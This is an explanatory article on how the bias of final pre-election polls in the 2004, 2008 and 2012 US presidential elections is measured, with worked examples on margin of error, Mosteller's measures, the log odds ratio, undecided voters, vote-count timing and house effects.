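# Polling bias in the final days of the 2004, 2008 and 2012 US presidential elections

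## Final polls, election results and the meaning of bias

A pre-election poll estimates how an electorate will vote by interviewing a small part of it. Unlike most survey estimates, this one can soon be checked against the actual result. Over many polls, the errors may fall on both sides of the result and roughly cancel. If they mostly fall on one side, statisticians call the polls biased. Several groups of researchers have measured this bias for the US presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Interpreting their findings takes some knowledge of how pollsters work and which errors chance can explain.

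### From interviews to an estimate

A pollster starts with a sample, usually of several hundred to about a thousand people. The people who answer never match the electorate exactly, so the pollster weights their answers. If voters under 30 make up 18% of the electorate but 9% of the sample, each respondent under 30 counts double. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) describes a common technique called raking, in which the pollster sets the weights so that the sample's breakdowns by age, sex, race and so on all match the population's.

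The likely-voter screen is harder to get right. Only about 57% of voting-age Americans voted for president in 2004, 58% in 2008 and 55% in 2012, so a pollster who talks to adults has to work out which of them will vote. Asking them is not enough. According to Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, Republicans are generally more likely than Democrats to vote, but the two may be about equally likely to say they intend to. Most pollsters therefore combine the answers to several questions about past voting, interest in the campaign and knowledge of how to vote.

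The way pollsters combine answers to identify likely voters can change a poll's result. Pew Research Center (2016) applied two methods to the same answers to seven questions in a survey from the 2014 congressional campaign, with the same assumption about turnout. One method produced a tie at 47% each, and the other gave Democrats a lead of 48% to 46%.

### Why the last polls count

Most pollsters ask how people would vote if the election were held today. If a July poll differs from the November result, the poll may have been wrong or opinion may have changed since. Opinion has less time to change after a late poll, and late polls do come closer to the result. Campbell's *Introduction—Assessments of the 2004 Presidential Vote Forecasts* reports an average error of 3.9 to 4.4 points for Gallup's polls between the party conventions and early September, compared with about 2 points for polls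 just before election day.

To separate polling error from voters' changes of mind, researchers use only polls completed shortly before the vote, with cut-offs ranging from 7 to 35 days. Even the shortest cut-off doesn't fully separate the two. *Polling Accuracy*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, points out that some people decide in the last days or on election day itself. A poll that was exactly right on Friday can therefore differ from the result on Tuesday, and a comparison with the vote counts that difference as polling error.

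### The results that the polls are compared with

In 2004 President George W. Bush, a Republican, won a second term against the Democratic senator John Kerry. Barack Obama, a Democrat, beat the Republican senator John McCain in 2008 and the former governor Mitt Romney in 2012. The official figures come from the Federal Election Commission's *Federal Elections 2004* (2005), *2008 Presidential Popular Vote Summary* and, for 2012, *Election Results for the U.S. President, the U.S. Senate*.

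| Year | Republican | Democrat | Republican minus Democrat, points | Republican two-party share | Electoral votes, Republican–Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bush 50.73% | Kerry 48.27% | +2.5 | 51.24% | 286–251 |
| 2008 | McCain 45.65% | Obama 52.93% | −7.3 | 46.31% | 173–365 |
| 2012 | Romney 47.20% | Obama 51.06% | −3.9 | 48.04% | 206–332 |

A candidate's two-party share is their vote divided by the combined vote for both major candidates. A poll that overstates the Republican's share by 1 point also understates the Democrat's by 1 point, so the error in the margin is about 2 points. Studies use both scales, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge the size of an error by a factor of two.

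States certify these results and may amend them well after the election; the 2012 table includes changes up to July 2013. A researcher who scores polls in the week after the vote uses an unfinished count, which can shift every poll's error by the same amount.

Electoral votes, not the national popular vote, decide who wins the presidency. According to the National Archives' *Electoral College*, each state has as many electors as members of Congress, the District of Columbia has three, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. In 48 states and the District, the winner of the statewide vote takes every elector. The federal government's public guide, also titled *Electoral College*, lists 2000 and 2016 among the years when the winner of the national vote lost the presidency.

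Bush won the 2004 popular vote by 3 million but came close to losing the election. He carried Ohio, with its 20 electors, by 118,601 votes out of 5.6 million, or 2.1 points. If Kerry had won Ohio, Bush would have finished with 266 electors and lost. In 2008 McCain won Missouri by 3,903 votes, and in 2012 Obama won Florida and its 29 electors by 0.9 points. A 3-point polling error that would matter little in California can put the wrong candidate ahead in states this close, which is why so much of the research on polling bias concerns state polls.

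### Sampling error

Sampling error is the random error that comes from interviewing some voters instead of all of them. Draw 800 names from a well-shaken hat and the share who back the Republican will be a little off. Draw another 800 and it will be off by a different amount. For a simple random sample of *n* people, from a population in which a share *p* supports a candidate, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the miss) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an even race and 800 respondents:

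√(0.5 × 0.5 / 800) = 0.0177, or about 1.8 points.

The estimate will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of error, ±3.5 points. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, and pollsters typically publish the margin for that case, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). For a candidate at 80%, the same sample would give ±2.8. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it to about 1.7 points takes four times as many interviews, or 3,200.

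A poll's published margin of error applies to one candidate's support. The margin on the lead is about twice as large, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains, because a sample with too many supporters of one candidate probably has too few of the other's. With 800 respondents, the margin on the lead is 7 points either way, so a candidate who leads by 5 could be behind because of sampling error alone. Even if the pollster does everything right, one poll in twenty should miss by more than its margin. Pew notes that HuffPost Pollster listed 590 national polls of the 2012 race, of which about 30 should have missed by more than their margins by chance.

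The usual formula also somewhat understates the margin of error. It assumes that everyone in the sample counts equally, but pollsters weight their respondents, which adds variability. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that many polling organisations report the simple formula's result anyway. They estimate that the standard error should be 30% larger for some leading polls, which would turn ±3.5 into ±4.5. The margin of sampling error does not strictly apply to online polls of volunteers, because nobody knows each person's chance of being in the sample.

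### Errors that the margin leaves out

All of this concerns luck in the draw. Other errors would remain if the pollster interviewed a million people.

Coverage error arises because some people have no chance of being selected for a poll. A pollster who dials only landlines cannot reach households that have only mobile phones, and if those households vote differently from others, the estimate will be wrong.

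Nonresponse bias comes from people the pollster could have reached but who don't answer. Average response rates in American surveys fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, according to Pew figures cited by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues. A low rate does not bias a poll if both candidates' supporters are equally likely to respond, but even a small difference between them can. If 10% of one side's voters and 9% of the other's respond in a tied race, the respondents will split about 52.6 to 47.4, a lead of more than 5 points. Weighting by age or race will not fix this if the difference is between supporters of different candidates within the same age and racial groups. This seems to happen in practice, as the same researchers cite evidence that supporters of the trailing candidate are less likely to respond, even after adjustment for demographics.

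Pollsters can misjudge turnout when they screen for likely voters. These errors are especially troublesome because pollsters use similar screens, so unexpectedly high turnout among young people, for example, can throw off nearly all of their estimates at once. Measurement error arises in the interview, when the wording or order of the questions changes the answers or respondents are not fully truthful about whom they support. Respondents may also understand a question differently from the pollster who wrote it, which survey researchers classify separately as specification error.

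*Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) argues that by reporting only the sampling margin, pollsters suggest that these other errors don't exist. Its evidence includes an AAPOR review of the 2020 election, in which 55% of polls missed by more than their reported margin. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the review measured errors on the lead, while the reported margins apply to a single candidate's share. Perfect random samples would fail this test about a third of the time, though 55% is still well above that rate.

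Pollsters cannot calculate these errors for a given poll in advance, so AAPOR holds that there is no measurable overall margin of error. Once the votes are counted, researchers can see the poll's total error.

### Bias and variance

The margin error in the table is the poll's margin minus the margin in the vote, where both margins are Republican minus Democratic. A positive error means that the poll overstated the Republican's margin. Suppose the Democrat wins by 2 points, so that the margin in the vote is −2. If five pollsters all have the Republican ahead by 1, each has a margin error of +3. If the five publish widely scattered margins instead, their errors are just as scattered.

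| Poll | Scattered polls: margin | Scattered polls: error | Agreeing polls: margin | Agreeing polls: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −5 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | −5 | −3 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| 5 | +2 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| Average | −2 | 0 | +1 | +3 |

The average miss, regardless of direction, is similar in the two groups, at 3.2 points for the scattered polls and 3 for the agreeing ones. But averaging the scattered polls gives the exact result, while averaging the agreeing polls gives the wrong winner, and adding another five hundred polls of the same sort would not correct it.

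Bias is the average signed error, and variance measures the spread of the errors around that average. The mean of the squared errors equals the bias squared plus the variance. For the scattered polls this gives 12 = 0² + 12, and for the agreeing polls 9 = 3² + 0. Averaging *n* independent polls divides the variance by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged.

Real polls have both kinds of error. The scattered polls have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which is what random sampling alone would produce in the lead with 800 respondents. It would therefore be rather suspicious if five real polls of that size all showed the same lead to the nearest point. The average of five such polls has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an average error of 1 or 2 points across them may be due to chance alone.

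Comparing polls before election day shows how much pollsters disagree but not which ones are biased, so the polls that agree look like the accurate ones. A sixth pollster who published −2 would have had a house effect (a pollster's typical difference from the others at the same time) of −3 and looked like an outlier, but would have been the only one to get the race right.

### Whose bias?

Bias is the average error over a particular set of polls, such as one pollster's polls in one state in one year, or every pollster's national polls in one year. A claim about bias means little unless it names the set, because the bias can change sign or vanish when the set changes. A pollster that is 3 points too Republican in Ohio and 3 points too Democratic in Nevada has no bias over the two states together, if it polled them equally often. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a similar pattern on a large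 scale. Across 4,221 polls of state races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014, the errors centred roughly on zero, but the polls of any one race tended to share an error, whose size averaged a little over 1 point of two-party share in presidential contests.

Polls can have small errors and still be biased toward one side. An analysis by the polling site 538, published in ABC7 New York's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*, found that late polls in competitive states in 2024 missed the margin by 2.94 points on average. State polls had not been more accurate in at least 25 years, but 538 still rated their bias as "medium".

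Bias in this sense does not imply wrongdoing. An honest pollster will show a bias if its likely-voter screen lets through too few young voters, while a pollster hired by a party may show none. Most pollsters have strong reasons to find and remove a bias, because the election result exposes it publicly. An average error cannot show whether anyone skewed the numbers on purpose.

### Where the polls come from

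Which polls make up the set depends in practice on who collected them, and most researchers rely on a few public collections.

- RealClearPolitics is a political news site that averages recent polls, national and state by state, and rates which states are toss-ups.
- Pollster.com, later HuffPost Pollster, listed polls and charted their trends. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues combined it with RealClearPolitics to get 7,040 state polls from the last 100 days of campaigns between 2004 and 2012.
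- FiveThirtyEight, later 538, is the forecasting site that the statistician Nate Silver founded in 2008. Its archive supplied 4,154 of the 4,221 late polls in the same study.
- PollingReport is a site that reproduces the questions and results of national polls, with dates and sample sizes.

Researchers who use different collections of polls may score the same pollster on different polls. They also need a rule for dating polls, because interviewing usually takes several days. By convention, they use the last day of interviews, so a poll dated within a three-week window may include answers given before the window began.

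## How a poll is scored against the result

Researchers use several formulas to measure a poll's error, and a pollster can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers also have to decide how to treat undecided respondents and which vote count to use.

Public Policy Polling (PPP), which interviews by automated phone call, questioned 1,096 likely voters in Colorado on 3 and 4 November 2012. Jensen's *Obama leads by 6 points in Colorado, 4 in Nevada* reports Obama at 52%, Romney at 46% and 3% undecided (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Obama won the state by 1,323,102 votes to 1,185,243, out of 2,569,522, or 51.49% to 46.13%, a margin of 5.37 points. The Federal Election Commission and the Colorado Secretary of State's *2012 State of Colorado Abstract of Votes Cast* agree on these totals.

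### Errors in percentage points

After polls wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman in 1948, a committee of social scientists investigated. One member, the statistician Frederick Mosteller, proposed eight ways to measure a poll's error. The third and fifth became the usual choices, according to *A Review and Proposal for a New Measure of Poll Accuracy* (Martin, Traugott and Kennedy, 2005). *Accuracy and Bias in the 2020 U.S. General Election Polls* (Panagopoulos, 2021) still used both.

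Write *r* and *d* for the Republican's and the Democrat's percentages in the poll, and *R* and *D* for their percentages in the vote.

Measure 5 = |(*r* − *d*) − (*R* − *D*)|

The margin error is the same calculation without the absolute value. For the PPP poll it is −6 − (−5.37) = −0.63, so PPP overstated Obama's lead by about 0.6 points. Rounding may explain even that difference, since a lead published as 52 to 46 could have been anything from 5 to 7 points before PPP rounded the figures.

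Measure 3 = (|*r* − *R*| + |*d* − *D*|) / 2

A poll's score is the average size of its errors on the two candidates' percentages. In 2012, PPP was 0.13 points too low on Romney and 0.51 too high on Obama, so its score was 0.32 points.

The two measures can give very different scores when a poll has many undecided respondents. *Transparency and Pre-Election Polls* (Traugott 2009) lists a final Fox News poll from 2008 with Obama ahead 50 to 43 and a CNN poll with Obama ahead 53 to 46. It gives the result as 52.9 to 45.7. Both polls had a 7-point lead, so both score 0.2 on measure 5. On measure 3, CNN scores 0.2 and Fox scores 2.8, because 7% of Fox's respondents backed neither candidate, which made its figures for both candidates too low. That difference doesn't show which side the polls favoured, so measure 5 is better for that purpose. The pollster Warren Mitofsky, who compared Mosteller's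 measures in 1998, also preferred measure 5, partly because it works the same way however many candidates are running.

The National Council on Public Polls, an association of polling organisations, reports a "candidate error", which is half of measure 5. PPP's candidate error is 0.32, the same as its measure 3. The two measures are equal whenever a poll is too high on one candidate and too low on the other. They differ for the Fox poll, whose candidate error is only 0.1.

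Candidate error has no sign, so it cannot show whether polls were biased toward one candidate. In *Perils of Polling in Election '08*, Keeter, Kiley and colleagues report an average candidate error of 0.8 points for 11 landline-only national polls. Five overstated Obama's margin, four understated it and two had it exactly right. If all nine inaccurate polls had overstated his margin by the same amounts, the average would still have been 0.8. A reader can double a published candidate error to get the size of the margin error, but has to look up each poll to find its direction.

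Error in two-party share keeps the sign. For the Republican it is

*r*/(*r* + *d*) − *R*/(*R* + *D*)

PPP had Romney at 46/98, or 46.94%, of the two-party vote, and he received 47.25%, so the error is −0.31 points. Two-party shares leave out undecided respondents and minor candidates, which makes it easier to compare polls with different numbers of them.

### The log odds ratio

Martin and colleagues proposed a measure that also has a sign and comes with a test of whether chance could explain the error. They start from the odds of a Republican choice, *r*/*d*, and divide the odds in the poll by the odds in the vote. Their measure, *A*, is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

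*A* = ln[(*r*/*d*) / (*R*/*D*)]

If the poll and the vote split the same way between the two parties, the ratio is 1 and *A* is 0. *A* is positive if the poll was too Republican and negative if it was too Democratic. The logarithm puts equal errors in either direction at equal distances from zero. In Colorado the odds were 46/52 = 0.885 in the poll and 0.896 in the vote, so *A* = ln(0.885/0.896), which is −0.013 when calculated from the unrounded odds.

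The value of *A* means little to most readers, so Martin and colleagues convert it to the equivalent error in a tied race, where the poll would have put the Republican at 100*e*^*A*/(1 + *e*^*A*)% instead of 50%. For PPP this gives 49.7%, an error of −0.3 points in share. In close races, multiplying *A* by 25 approximates the error in share, and multiplying it by 50 approximates the error in margin. This approximation fails in lopsided states. A poll that overstates the Republican's share by 2 points has an *A* of 0.08 if the true split is 50–50, but 0.13 if the Republican really has 80%.

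The significance test needs the variance of *A*. A share *p* among *n* respondents has a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the log odds change by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for each unit of change in *p*. Multiplying the variance by the square of that rate gives

Var(*A*) ≈ 1/(*n* × *r* × *d*)

where *r* and *d* are now shares of the two-party total and *n* counts only the respondents who chose one of the two candidates. The vote adds nothing to the variance because it is not a sample. About 1,074 of PPP's respondents chose Obama or Romney, so the standard error is √(1/(1,074 × 0.469 × 0.531)) = 0.061. The 95% limits for an unbiased poll are 1.96 times that, or ±0.12, and PPP's −0.013 is well inside.

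Some very poor polls also fall within the limit. Martin and colleagues give the example of a poll of 900 people in the 2002 race for governor of Alabama, which had the Republican ahead by 45 to 39. The Republican won by about 0.2 points, so the poll was nearly 6 points out on the margin. Its *A* was 0.138, just under the limit of 0.143, so it did not count as significantly biased. The limit for PPP's Colorado poll is also equivalent to about 6 points of margin. Panagopoulos found no significant bias in any of 28 final national polls in 2012, although 22 of them overstated Romney. With limits this wide, that is weak evidence that the individual polls were unbiased.

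Like the usual margin of error, the formula ignores weighting, so an *A* just past the limit may still be due to chance.

The measure works better for groups of polls. For the 19 final national polls of 2000, Martin and colleagues found an average *A* of 0.063, with a standard error of 0.012 calculated from the scatter among the polls. On average, the polls overstated the Republican share by about 1.6 points, far more than chance would produce. The measure also had the expected sign where the direction of the bias was already known. The average was strongly Republican for the 1948 polls, and in the 2002 state races it was −0.158 for Democratic pollsters and +0.070 for Republican ones.

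*A* adds little to measure 5 for ranking pollsters within a single election. When Martin and colleagues ranked the 2000 polls by each measure, the rankings from *A* and measure 5 had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.81 for *A* and measure 3.

### What to do with undecided respondents

Nobody can vote "undecided", so a poll with 5% undecided cannot match the result exactly on every percentage. Some pollsters assign these people to candidates before publishing and others don't. A researcher who scores both kinds has to put them on the same footing. Martin and colleagues list four ways, which they take from Mitofsky:

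- allocate the undecided in proportion to the candidates' support in the poll
- split them evenly between the two major candidates
- give all of them to the challenger, if an incumbent is running
- drop them and recalculate the percentages

Dropping undecided voters gives the same two-party split as allocating them in proportion to each candidate's support. The researcher can also use the published figures unchanged. The table applies each method to the 3% who were undecided in PPP's Colorado poll.

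| Treatment | Obama | Romney | Margin error | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as published | 52 | 46 | −0.6 | −0.013 |
| Drop, or allocate in proportion | 53.1 | 46.9 | −0.8 | −0.013 |
| Split evenly | 53.5 | 47.5 | −0.6 | −0.009 |
| Give all to the challenger | 52 | 49 | +2.4 | +0.051 |

The challenger rule turns a poll that leaned very slightly toward Obama into one that leaned 2.4 points toward Romney. It would shift the margin error of every 2012 poll toward Romney by the size of the poll's undecided group. In 2004 the challenger was the Democrat, so the rule would shift every poll's error toward the Democrats instead. It would have no effect in 2008, when no incumbent was running. If a researcher used the rule for all three elections, part of the measured swing in bias between 2004 and 2012 would come from the rule.

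There is some evidence for assigning undecided voters to the challenger. On the AAPOR mailing list (2008), Nick Panagakis described an analysis of national polls from 1956 to 1996, using figures from before the pollsters allocated undecided voters. In 72% of 26 cases, undecided voters appeared to have gone to the challenger. But the period had only 11 presidential elections, so many of the cases must come from the same years and the sample is smaller than it looks. Even if most undecided voters usually go to the challenger, the rule goes further by assigning all of them to the challenger.

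Martin and colleagues favour proportional allocation. They cite experiments in which offering people a "no opinion" option changed how many chose it but hardly changed the split among everyone else. Pollsters' methods affect the number of undecided respondents in much the same way. For example, using a secret ballot or asking a few questions about issues first will reduce it. If one pollster has 10% undecided and another has 2% mainly because they ask differently, it makes no sense to score them differently for it.

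If undecided voters are left unallocated, a poll can have the right split between the candidates and still get the margin wrong. Suppose the Republican wins by 60 to 40 and a poll had 54 to 36 with 10% undecided. The poll's lead is 18 points instead of 20, a margin error of −2. With half the sample undecided, at 30 to 20, the error would be −10. In both cases *A* is 0, because the odds are still 1.5. This is the main advantage of *A* over the margin, but it in effect assumes that the undecided split like everyone else. If they don't, the difference shows up in *A* as polling error.

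Pew Research Center's *Obama Leads McCain 52% to 46% in Campaign's Final Days* (2008) reports that Pew's final poll of 2008 found 49% supporting Obama, 42% supporting McCain and 7% undecided. It gives a headline estimate of 52% to 46%. The certified result was 52.9% to 45.7%. The headline estimate had a smaller error than the raw figures on measure 3 (0.6 points compared with 3.8) but a larger margin error (+1.3 compared with +0.3). *A* was −0.006 for the raw figures and +0.025 for the headline estimate. The raw figures were therefore slightly too Republican when measured by margin, but slightly too Democratic when measured by odds.

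The treatment of undecided voters can also change how pollsters rank. Pew Research Center's *Obama Gains Edge in Campaign's Final Days* (2012) put Obama ahead by 48 to 45 before allocating undecided voters and 50 to 47 after. Daily Kos' *Most accurate national popular vote pollsters* (2012) lists PPP's final national figure as 50 to 48. Obama won by 3.9 points, so Pew's published margin was off by 0.9 points and PPP's by 1.9. If all undecided voters were given to Romney instead, PPP's remaining 2% would make its race a tie, an error of 3.9 points. In Pew's raw figures, 7% backed neither man, and some of them supported minor candidates. If more than 3 of those 7 points were undecided, Romney would lead in Pew's poll, and PPP would rank above Pew.

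### Which count is the result

A poll's score on any of these measures also depends on when the researcher takes the vote count. The morning after the 2012 election, KRDO's *Election Results 2012* (2012) showed Obama winning Colorado by 51% to 47% with 94% of precincts reporting. A later study of battleground-state polls uses a 4.7-point win, 51.2% to 46.5%. The certified margin was 5.37 points. The table shows how PPP's poll scores against the study's figures and the certified ones.

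| Measure | Against a 4.7-point win | Against the certified result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Measure 5, with sign (margin error) | −1.30 | −0.63 |
| Candidate error | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Error in two-party share | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| *A* | −0.026 | −0.013 |

Scoring against the certified count instead of the study's figure makes every Colorado poll about 0.7 points more Republican. This halves PPP's error on every measure but increases the error of pollsters that underestimated Obama's lead. YouGov's last Colorado poll had Obama ahead by only 1 point, and its margin error grows from +3.7 to +4.4. The study covers 11 states in 2012, so if each state counts equally, correcting Colorado alone would raise the study's average error for that year by only about 0.06 points.

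The national count in 2012 changed by more than this. KRDO listed 60.3 million votes for Obama and 57.6 million for Romney with 99% of precincts reporting, but the certified totals were 5.6 million higher for Obama and 3.4 million higher for Romney. Obama won about 62% of the major-party votes added later, and his lead grew from about 2.3 points to 3.9.

Panagopoulos, a political scientist then at Fordham University, had already ranked the final national polls of 28 organisations by *A*. The first version, which Daily Kos published on 7 November, measured the polls against an Obama lead of 1.7 points. A second used a lead of 2.2 points. Good Authority's *The Accuracy of the Final National Polls* (2012) reported the second version's findings the same day and noted that votes were still being counted. The 28 polls had Obama ahead by 1.07 points on average, so their average margin error was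 +0.6 points by the first count, +1.1 by the second and +2.8 by the certified count.

The rankings changed just as much. Henning's *Which public poll came closest to the actual 2012 presidential election results?* reproduces the ranking based on a 2.2-point Obama lead. Fordham's site has a third ranking under the same title, credited to Panagopoulos. Its text still gives the 2.2-point lead, but its list marks only two pollsters as having overstated Obama, which would fit a lead of 3 to 4 points. The places below count every pollster, including ties.

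| Pollster | Obama's lead in the poll | Place at 1.7 points | Place at 2.2 points | Place in the later list | Margin error, certified count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 2 | 1st | 3rd | 9th | +1.9 |
| Pew | 3 | 13th | 7th | 2nd | +0.9 |
| Democracy Corps | 4 | 23rd | 15th | 1st | −0.1 |

Democracy Corps, a Democratic polling group, rose from near the bottom of the accuracy rankings to the top. Between those two rankings, on 10 November, Daily Kos put Obama's lead at 2.7 points in *Updated most accurate pollster list Angus Reid 1* (2012), expected it to reach about 3, and named Angus-Reid the best pollster of the year. Headlines such as Outside the Beltway's *Study*, which called PPP the most accurate pollster of 2012, were out of date within days.

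Much the same had happened in 2008. *On Target* (2008), a note on the Republican strategist Karl Rove's website, compared the final polls with Obama's 6.2-point lead in the votes counted by 6 November. Pew and Rasmussen were closest, both with Obama ahead by 6. Fordham's early ranking used almost the same margin and put the same two first. The Gospel Coalition reported that, in this ranking, 17 of 23 pollsters had overstated Obama's lead and only 4 had understated it. A reader then pointed out that the vote count was incomplete and that Fordham's later analysis ranked eight other pollsters above Pew and Rasmussen.

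Obama's certified margin in 2008 was 7.3 points, 1.1 points larger than in the early count. Using the certified margin shifts every poll's error 1.1 points toward the Republicans, enough to reverse the direction of the error for polls near the result. Fox News, CNN and Ipsos all had Obama ahead by 7, which overstated his lead by 0.8 points compared with the early count but understated it by 0.3 compared with the certified result.

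## Pollster bias and industry bias in the national polls

The last national polls leaned a little toward the Democrats in 2004, hardly at all in 2008 and clearly toward the Republicans in 2012. The table below covers only polls from the final week. Panagopoulos collected the averages from three studies: Traugott's *The Accuracy of the National Preelection Polls in the 2004 Presidential Election* (2005), Panagopoulos's study of the 2008 polls (2009), and Panagopoulos and Farrer's *Preelection Poll Accuracy and Bias in the 2012 General Elections* (2014). The last column multiplies the log odds measure *A* by 50 to give a rough estimate of the error in the margin.

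| Year | Polls | Average size of the margin error | Average *A* | Average margin error, with sign (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 19 | 2.1 | −0.024 | −1.2 |
| 2008 | 20 | 1.5 | −0.013 | −0.7 |
| 2012 | 21 | 2.8 | +0.054 | +2.7 |

In 2008 the typical poll missed by 1.5 points, but the errors went in both directions, so averaging the polls removed most of the error. Averaging removed very little of the error in 2012.

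The national polls did not miss badly by historical standards in any of the three years. The average miss from 1956 to 2020 was 3.1 points, and the 2008 miss was the smallest in that period. The direction of the industry's bias also varies between elections. The average *A* was positive in 2000 and 2012 and negative in the other five elections from 1996 to 2020.

### The pollsters at each end

Traugott's 19 polls for 2004 ranged from Harris's online poll, which had Kerry ahead by 3 points, to Newsweek's, which had Bush ahead by 6. Bush won by 2.5, so their margin errors were −5.5 and +3.5. Fourteen of the 19 understated Bush's lead. His average lead across the 19 was 1.0 point, an error of −1.5, which is slightly larger than the error converted from *A*. Fox News had Kerry ahead by 2 points and the Democratic group Democracy Corps had him ahead by 1, so a sponsor's politics did not reliably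 predict the direction of the error.

Part of the lean toward Kerry came from decisions that pollsters made after the interviews. According to Pew Research Center's *Pre-Election Polls Largely Accurate* (2004), Gallup had Bush ahead by 49% to 47% before it made its final estimate of 49% to 49%. The change increased its understatement of Bush's lead from 0.5 to 2.5 points. Many analysts expected late deciders to turn against the incumbent, but in the exit poll those who had decided in the last three days favoured Kerry by only 53% to 44%. Pew had questioned its undecided respondents further and expected them to split about evenly, with a small advantage for Kerry. Its final estimate of 51% to 48% for Bush missed his margin by half a point.

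Pollsters also disagreed about how many Democrats would vote. Slate (2004) compared the pollsters' methods with their results and put assumptions about party identification first among three crucial factors. Several pollsters had assumed that the electorate would resemble the average of the previous three, in which Democrats outnumbered Republicans by several points. The exit poll found equal numbers, at 37% each. If 90% of each party's supporters vote for its candidate and 10% for the other, a pollster who assumes a 4-point Democratic advantage in party identification when there is none will overstate the Democrat's margin by 3.2 points (4 × 0.8).

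The Battleground poll shows how far such judgements can move a result. The Democratic firm Lake and the Republican firm Tarrance ran it together, but each published its own projection. Lake had Kerry ahead by 2.1 points and Tarrance had Bush ahead by 3.4. Sampling error can't explain any of that 5.5-point gap, because both projections came from the same interviews.

Keeter and colleagues report the National Council on Public Polls' scores for 17 national telephone polls of the 2008 election. Nine overstated Obama's margin, five understated it and three matched it exactly. Chance alone would often produce a split of nine to five. The average candidate error was 0.8 points, which corresponds to 1.6 points on the margin, close to Panagopoulos's 1.5 for a slightly different set of polls. Gallup had one of the largest errors, at −3.7, because it put Obama ahead by 11 points and he won by 7.3.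 The Investor's Business Daily/TIPP tracking poll that finished on 2 November understated his margin, putting him ahead by 4.5 points, an error of +2.8, though nearly a tenth of its respondents backed neither Obama nor McCain.

In 2012 the Associated Press and GfK had Romney ahead by 2 points and National Journal had Obama ahead by 5, for errors of +5.9 and −1.1 points, where a positive error is too Republican. Both polls ended more than a week before the election. Among polls that ran into the last week, errors ranged from almost zero for Democracy Corps to +4.9 for Gallup and Rasmussen, which each had Romney ahead by 1.

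### Small errors on the same side

Panagopoulos and Farrer concluded that the 2012 polls tended to overestimate Republican support but that significant bias was scarce. The early version of the study found that 22 of 28 pollsters overstated Romney's support, none of them significantly. A single poll of 1,000 people has to miss the margin between the candidates by about 6 points before the error is statistically significant, so a pollster can miss by 3 points without showing significant bias.

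The standard error of the lead is 3.2 points in one such poll and 3.2/√28, or 0.6 points, in the average of 28 independent ones. An error of 3 points is therefore unremarkable in any one poll but is five standard errors in the average, so an industry can have a clear bias even when no single pollster does.

A sign test needs even less information. It ignores the sizes of the errors and counts only their directions. If each poll were equally likely to miss on either side, independently of the others, the number overstating Romney would behave like the number of heads in 28 coin tosses. The chance of 22 or more is

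[C(28,22) + C(28,23) + … + C(28,28)] / 2²⁸ = 499,178 / 268,435,456 = 0.0019

where C(28,22) is the number of ways to choose which 22 of the 28 polls overstated Romney. An imbalance that large in Obama's favour would have been just as notable, so the usual practice is to double the figure, to 0.0037, or about 1 in 270.

The polls weren't fully independent, though. PPP, YouGov and JZ Analytics each appear twice in Panagopoulos's ranking, under different sponsors, and all six of those polls overstated Romney. Counting each firm once leaves 19 of 25 polls overstating him and raises the probability to 0.015. More overlap would weaken the result further. If the 28 polls carried only as much information as 14 independent ones, 11 of them overstating Romney, the probability would be 0.057, above the conventional 5% threshold.

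The figure of 22 polls overstating Romney is based on an early vote count in which Obama led by 2.2 points. Against Obama's certified lead of 3.9 points, 26 of the 28 polls overstated Romney, and the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance falls to about 3 in a million. Even with a generous allowance for overlap, chance is very unlikely to explain that result.

The spread of the leads also suggests that the 28 polls were not independent. The leads had a standard deviation of 1.65 points, but sampling error alone should have produced about 3, given the sample sizes that most of the pollsters reported. One innocent explanation is that weighting to a stable characteristic, such as party or past vote, removes some of the random variation. A less innocent one is that pollsters look at each other's figures and adjust their own assumptions when their results seem out of line.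 The leads alone don't show which happened.

The sign test rules out luck in the separate samples but doesn't identify the cause of the error. Pollsters may have reached too few Obama supporters or screened out too many, or some voters may have moved to Obama after the interviews. Old polls explain little of the error, because the average for the final week was nearly the same as for all 28 pollsters. Averaging the polls didn't remove the error either. The American Presidency Project's *Real Clear Politics Average Accuracy Record* gives RealClearPolitics' final average for 2012 as 49% to 48% for Obama, an error of +2.9 points. In 2008 the site's average was 52% to 45% for Obama, an error of +0.3.

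### Why house effects are not biases

Before an election, anyone can see that some pollsters are more favourable to one party than others are. It is tempting to call the outliers biased. A simple model shows what is missing. Write a poll's Republican-minus-Democratic margin as

*y* = *T* + *h* + *e*

where *T* is true support on the day of the poll, *h* is a constant for the pollster and *e* is random noise. Now add any number *c* to true support and subtract it from every pollster's constant:

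*y* = (*T* + *c*) + (*h* − *c*) + *e*

A race in which the Republican trails by 1 point and the pollsters are right on average produces the same polls as one in which the Republican trails by 4 and the pollsters are, on average, 3 points too Republican. More polls cannot distinguish the two cases, because *c* (here 3 points) cancels out in every poll. Analysts get round this by requiring the pollsters' constants to average zero. The constants are then house effects, which measure each pollster relative to the others.

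The election result supplies the missing number. Three final polls from 2012 illustrate the change, if we ignore the noise for now.

| Pollster | Margin in the poll | House effect among the three | Margin error against the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | +1 | +2.7 | +4.9 |
| PPP | −2 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Democracy Corps | −4 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Average | −1.7 | 0 | +2.2 |

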